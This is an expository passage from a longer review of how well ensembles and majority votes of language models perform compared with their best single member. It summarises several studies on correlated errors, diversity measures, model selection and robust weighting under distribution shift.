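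Sometimes every voting model misses the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models missed on *MMLU-Pro*, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. If the models had guessed randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100% across the 160 questions.

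### Three-model votes against their best member

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested how often a group's vote beats its best member. Kim started with 30 models and 500 random MMLU-Pro questions, kept the 356 questions on which every model gave a readable answer, and tested all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models. A vote counted as right only if more than half the group's members were right.

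| Group size | Groups | Vote beats best member | Same, with the best member chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 9.98% | 18.71% |
| 4 | 27,405 | 0% | 1.23% |

Under the voting rule, a pair can't beat its better member, because its vote is right only when both members are right. Groups of four are also at a disadvantage, because a 2–2 split counts as wrong. When the most common answer was used instead, 4.52% of them beat their best member. The overall rate of 1.27% therefore mostly reflects the rule, and the result for three models is more informative.

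The last column is closer to a practitioner's situation. For each of 20 random splits, Kim picked the member that scored best on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. That member was not always the best on the other half, which helps explain why the vote won more often. Halving the test also makes each comparison noisier, so some of the extra wins may be luck.

In every group, at least one other member correctly answered a question that the best member missed. With 356 questions, this could easily happen through a lucky guess. The result shows that a perfect method of picking answers would help, but it doesn't show that such a method exists.

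The 144 excluded questions were harder, with a mean accuracy of 65.9% compared with 79.1% for the rest. When Kim scored each group on every question that its own members had answered readably, the share of three-model votes that beat their best member fell slightly, to 8.05%. A repeat with 29 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gave an overall rate of 1.09%, close to the original 1.27%.

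### Diversity measures that mostly reflect accuracy

The audit also tested whether diversity measures predict which groups gain from voting. The difficulty is that several of these measures are tied to accuracy by arithmetic. For a pair of models, let $a$ be the share of questions that both get right, $b$ and $c$ the shares that only one gets right, and $d$ the share that both get wrong. Their mean accuracy is $a + (b+c)/2$. Since the four shares add up to 1,

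$$1 - \text{mean accuracy} = d + \tfrac12(b+c),$$

which is the double-fault rate plus half the disagreement rate. The same holds for larger groups when both rates are averaged over pairs. In the earlier example of three voters with 80% accuracy, 4% + 16% and 10% + 10% both give the required 20%. Once mean accuracy is fixed, an extra point of disagreement means exactly half a point less double fault, so the two measures contain the same information.

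Kim also used "strict diversity", the share of questions that at least one member of a pair gets wrong, and focal diversity, a measure developed for language models and based on how many other members fail when a given member does. The table shows how each measure rank-correlates with the vote's gain over its best member in groups of three.

| Measure | Before controlling for accuracy | After controlling for best and mean accuracy |
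|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | −0.667 | +0.292 |
| Focal diversity | −0.537 | +0.049 |
| Double-fault rate | −0.449 | −0.432 |

Strict diversity had a correlation of 0.991 with one minus mean accuracy, so it almost entirely measured how weak the members were. The first column therefore doesn't show that diversity itself harms a vote. Strict diversity's positive correlation after the adjustment isn't reliable either, because it fell to +0.092 under a more flexible adjustment and to about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models.

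The double-fault rate was the most consistent signal. At equal accuracy, groups that shared more errors gained less from voting, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.57 across the main variations of the test. (The table's correlations for disagreement aren't exactly these with the sign flipped, because they use ranks.) The correlation nearly vanished among models of Chinese origin. The double-fault rate was also a poor predictor of whether a three-model vote would beat its best member. Given one vote that did and one that didn't, it ranked the successful one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

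This agrees with Kuncheva and Whitaker's finding that diversity measures are poor predictors of an ensemble's gain over its best member. The signal from the double-fault rate was also much weaker on hard questions (about −0.2) than on easier ones (−0.75 or stronger). The double-fault rate may therefore be least useful under a shift to harder questions, when the choice of members matters most.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

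The same gap between a vote and its best member appears on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average member | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best member (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one member right | 98.4% |

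The vote scored nearly ten points higher than the average member and beat 11 of the 15 models, but lost to the other four. The best model's lead is unlikely to be luck, since that model was significantly more accurate than each of the others. Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's losses on shared errors. They report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

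They conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no way of combining them without labels can recover this knowledge. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for the first claim, because 15 independent random guessers would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions ($1 - 0.75^{15}$). The second claim goes beyond their test, which covered only a vote of all 15 models. A vote among the strongest three or five might have done better.

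A few questions resembled a real distribution shift. One concerned a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe is too recent to be in the models' training data, and only one model answered it correctly. Two others referred to a document that the models never received. Adding more models to the vote would not supply the missing information.

Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all members are wrong on the same share $\beta$ of the questions, no method that must return one of their answers can have an accuracy above $1-\beta$. This limit applies to voting and to routers, which pick one model for each question. With 15 models on a mixed set of questions, the best model scored 92.3% and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so the largest possible gain was 4.4 points. Chen tried four routers, and none clearly achieved any of this gain. One router,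 a language model given a description of each member's strengths, sent every question to the best model.

Multiple-choice questions can make this limit look higher than it is, because at least one model in the ensemble will often guess correctly. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without giving answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

Diversity can still help. In Chen's results, when the members were of similar quality, an ensemble of less correlated models beat one that relied on repeated answers from the same model.

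### Selecting models by the information they add

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, ask which $k$ models to query when the budget is too small to query them all. They turn each question into a true-or-false one by proposing an answer that is correct half the time. They prove that if the models' errors are independent, the best choice is the $k$ most accurate models.

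With correlated errors, a slightly weaker model may be more useful than another strong one. Their method therefore starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers reveal most about the truth, given the answers already available. If errors are equally likely on true and false statements, the information that model $j$ adds to a set $S$ is

$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S),$$

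where $Y$ is the truth, $X$ stands for answers, $E$ for errors, and $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises answers that the set already predicts. The third restores credit when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose that a model with 80% accuracy is already in the set and that the next candidate is equally accurate. The table gives each term in bits.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Overlap in answers | Pattern in errors | Information added |
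|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.278 | −1.000 | +0.722 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.278 | −0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Never wrong together | 0.278 | −0.029 | +0.073 | 0.322 |

A copy adds nothing. Two models that are never wrong together are the most useful, because whenever they agree, they must be right.

Turkmen and colleagues estimate these terms from labelled questions. To combine the chosen models, they also use the labels to work out which answer is more likely to be right for each pattern of votes. On medical questions, five models selected this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the test runs, so the gain over it was probably about half a percentage point, and the ensemble required five times as many queries.

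The method chose fairly strong models from different companies. A rival rule that used only the first two terms gave too much weight to diversity. Its third choice was GPT-4.1-nano, which had an accuracy of 66.8% and ranked eleventh of 12.

On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the error fell to 14.1% with six models but rose to 17.1% with all 13, which was worse than the best model alone. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, and Turkmen and colleagues had only 8,000 labelled examples to learn them from. Pruning helped here because it left fewer patterns to estimate.

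The labelled examples and the test questions came from the same collections. A distribution shift that changed which models tend to be wrong on the same questions would undermine both the choice of models and the method of combining their votes.

### The error floor

Even with perfect estimates, correlated voters can't reach perfect accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues give each model a hidden score on every question,

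$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is a factor common to all models, such as how easy the question is, $\xi_j$ is specific to model $j$, and all are independent standard normal variables. A model with accuracy $\alpha$ errs when its score falls below $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. The latent correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores.

With unlimited voters, the individual factors average out and only $U$ matters. If $\sqrt{\rho}\,U$ is below the threshold, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong. The error therefore approaches

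$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

If each voter is 80% accurate and the latent correlation is 0.5, the vote's accuracy can approach about 88% but never exceed it. The lowest possible error rate is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.2)/\sqrt{0.5}) = \Phi(-0.842/0.707) = \Phi(-1.19)$, or 11.7%.

| Voters | Independent errors | Latent correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
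| 3 | 89.6% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88.3% |

A single model with 90% accuracy would beat any number of these correlated voters, and the correlation need not look extreme in the data. At a latent correlation of 0.5, two models are both wrong on 8.7% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

Real models may fail together more often than this formula implies. Turkmen and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the errors of 12 models on the medical questions. But Chen found that 67 models were all wrong on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems, while a version of the formula with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would look the same as shared failures. Still, Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often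 all the models fail, just as pairwise statistics couldn't distinguish the 70% vote from the 90% one among three voters.

### Weighting language models under shift

The Robust Satisficing Ensemble of Cetinkaya and colleagues provides a direct test under distribution shift, because the data used to set its weights differ from the test data in a known way. Shift here means a difference from the weight-setting data, not from the language models' training data.

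To find weights with low fragility to changes in the class mix, the method follows a loop:

1. Calculate the ensemble's Brier score on each class, using labelled source data.
2. Find the class mix that is most damaging at the current weights.
3. Choose new weights that lower the score under that mix, with a penalty for moving far from the old ones.
4. Repeat until the weights barely change.

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight open models with up to 24 billion parameters. The method needs each model's probability for every class, so it cannot use services that return only an answer.

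The first tests used label shift, a change only in the mix of classes. SST-5 contains film reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive, and TREC contains questions of six types. For each dataset, the share of the class that was hardest for the models rose gradually until the test contained nothing else. The table shows the two extremes.

| Accuracy | SST-5, source mix | SST-5, hardest class only | TREC, source mix | TREC, hardest class only |
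|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 48.6% | 26.2% | 70.6% | 53.3% |
| Best member on each test | 52.9% | 35.3% | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| Equal weights | 52.1% | 25.1% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 48.0% | 36.3% | 77.6% | 72.0% |

Under the full shift, the learned weights beat equal weights by more than ten points on both datasets, but they beat the best member by only one or two points. On SST-5 without a shift, they scored four points below equal weights and slightly below the average member.

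On the hardest SST-5 class, the equally weighted ensemble was less accurate than its average member. Most of the models were wrong on most of these reviews, so combining them equally tended to give the wrong answer too. Averaging probabilities guarantees a Brier score at least as good as the members' average, but it doesn't guarantee the same for accuracy.

Source accuracy would have been a bad basis for pruning here. Mistral-7B was the least accurate of the eight models on the SST-5 source mix, at 39.4%, but the most accurate on the hardest class. The accuracy of the top model on the source mix fell from 52.9% to 26.9%.

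These conditions favour the method because it is designed for this kind of change. Cetinkaya and colleagues also set its tolerance for extra source loss separately for each dataset, while they kept the other methods' settings fixed.

The gains were smaller under natural shifts. For HuffPost, the weights were set on news headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on headlines from 2016 to 2018. The ensemble reached 78.8%, compared with 78.2% for the best single model. On CivilComments, which tests how well models detect toxic comments about different demographic groups, the ensemble scored 72.1% and the best single model 71.6%. The ensemble's worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, about one point above the highest worst-group accuracy of any single model. Cetinkaya and colleagues don't report results for equal weights on either dataset, so the ensemble's large advantage over equal weights under label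 shift may not hold here.

In another test, the models had to find a letter hidden among 500 meaningless tokens. The letter was at the end of the sequence in the source data and in the middle at test, which is a covariate shift. The method scored 6.6 points higher than weights chosen only to minimise source loss. But Cetinkaya and colleagues had first replaced Gemma-3-12B, one of their usual eight models, because it handled the task too well on its own. Someone who could identify such a model in advance might not need an ensemble.

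Cetinkaya and colleagues also changed the pool of models for the label-shift tests. On TREC, the method averaged 74.1% over all levels of shift. Adding four near-copies of the strongest model, or three weak models, left this average unchanged, so the weights already dealt with redundant and poor members. Removing one model at a time lowered the average to 73.7%, and random subsets of two to seven models averaged 70.5%. Pruning would still save computation. They did not test whether one larger model could do better with the same amount of computation.
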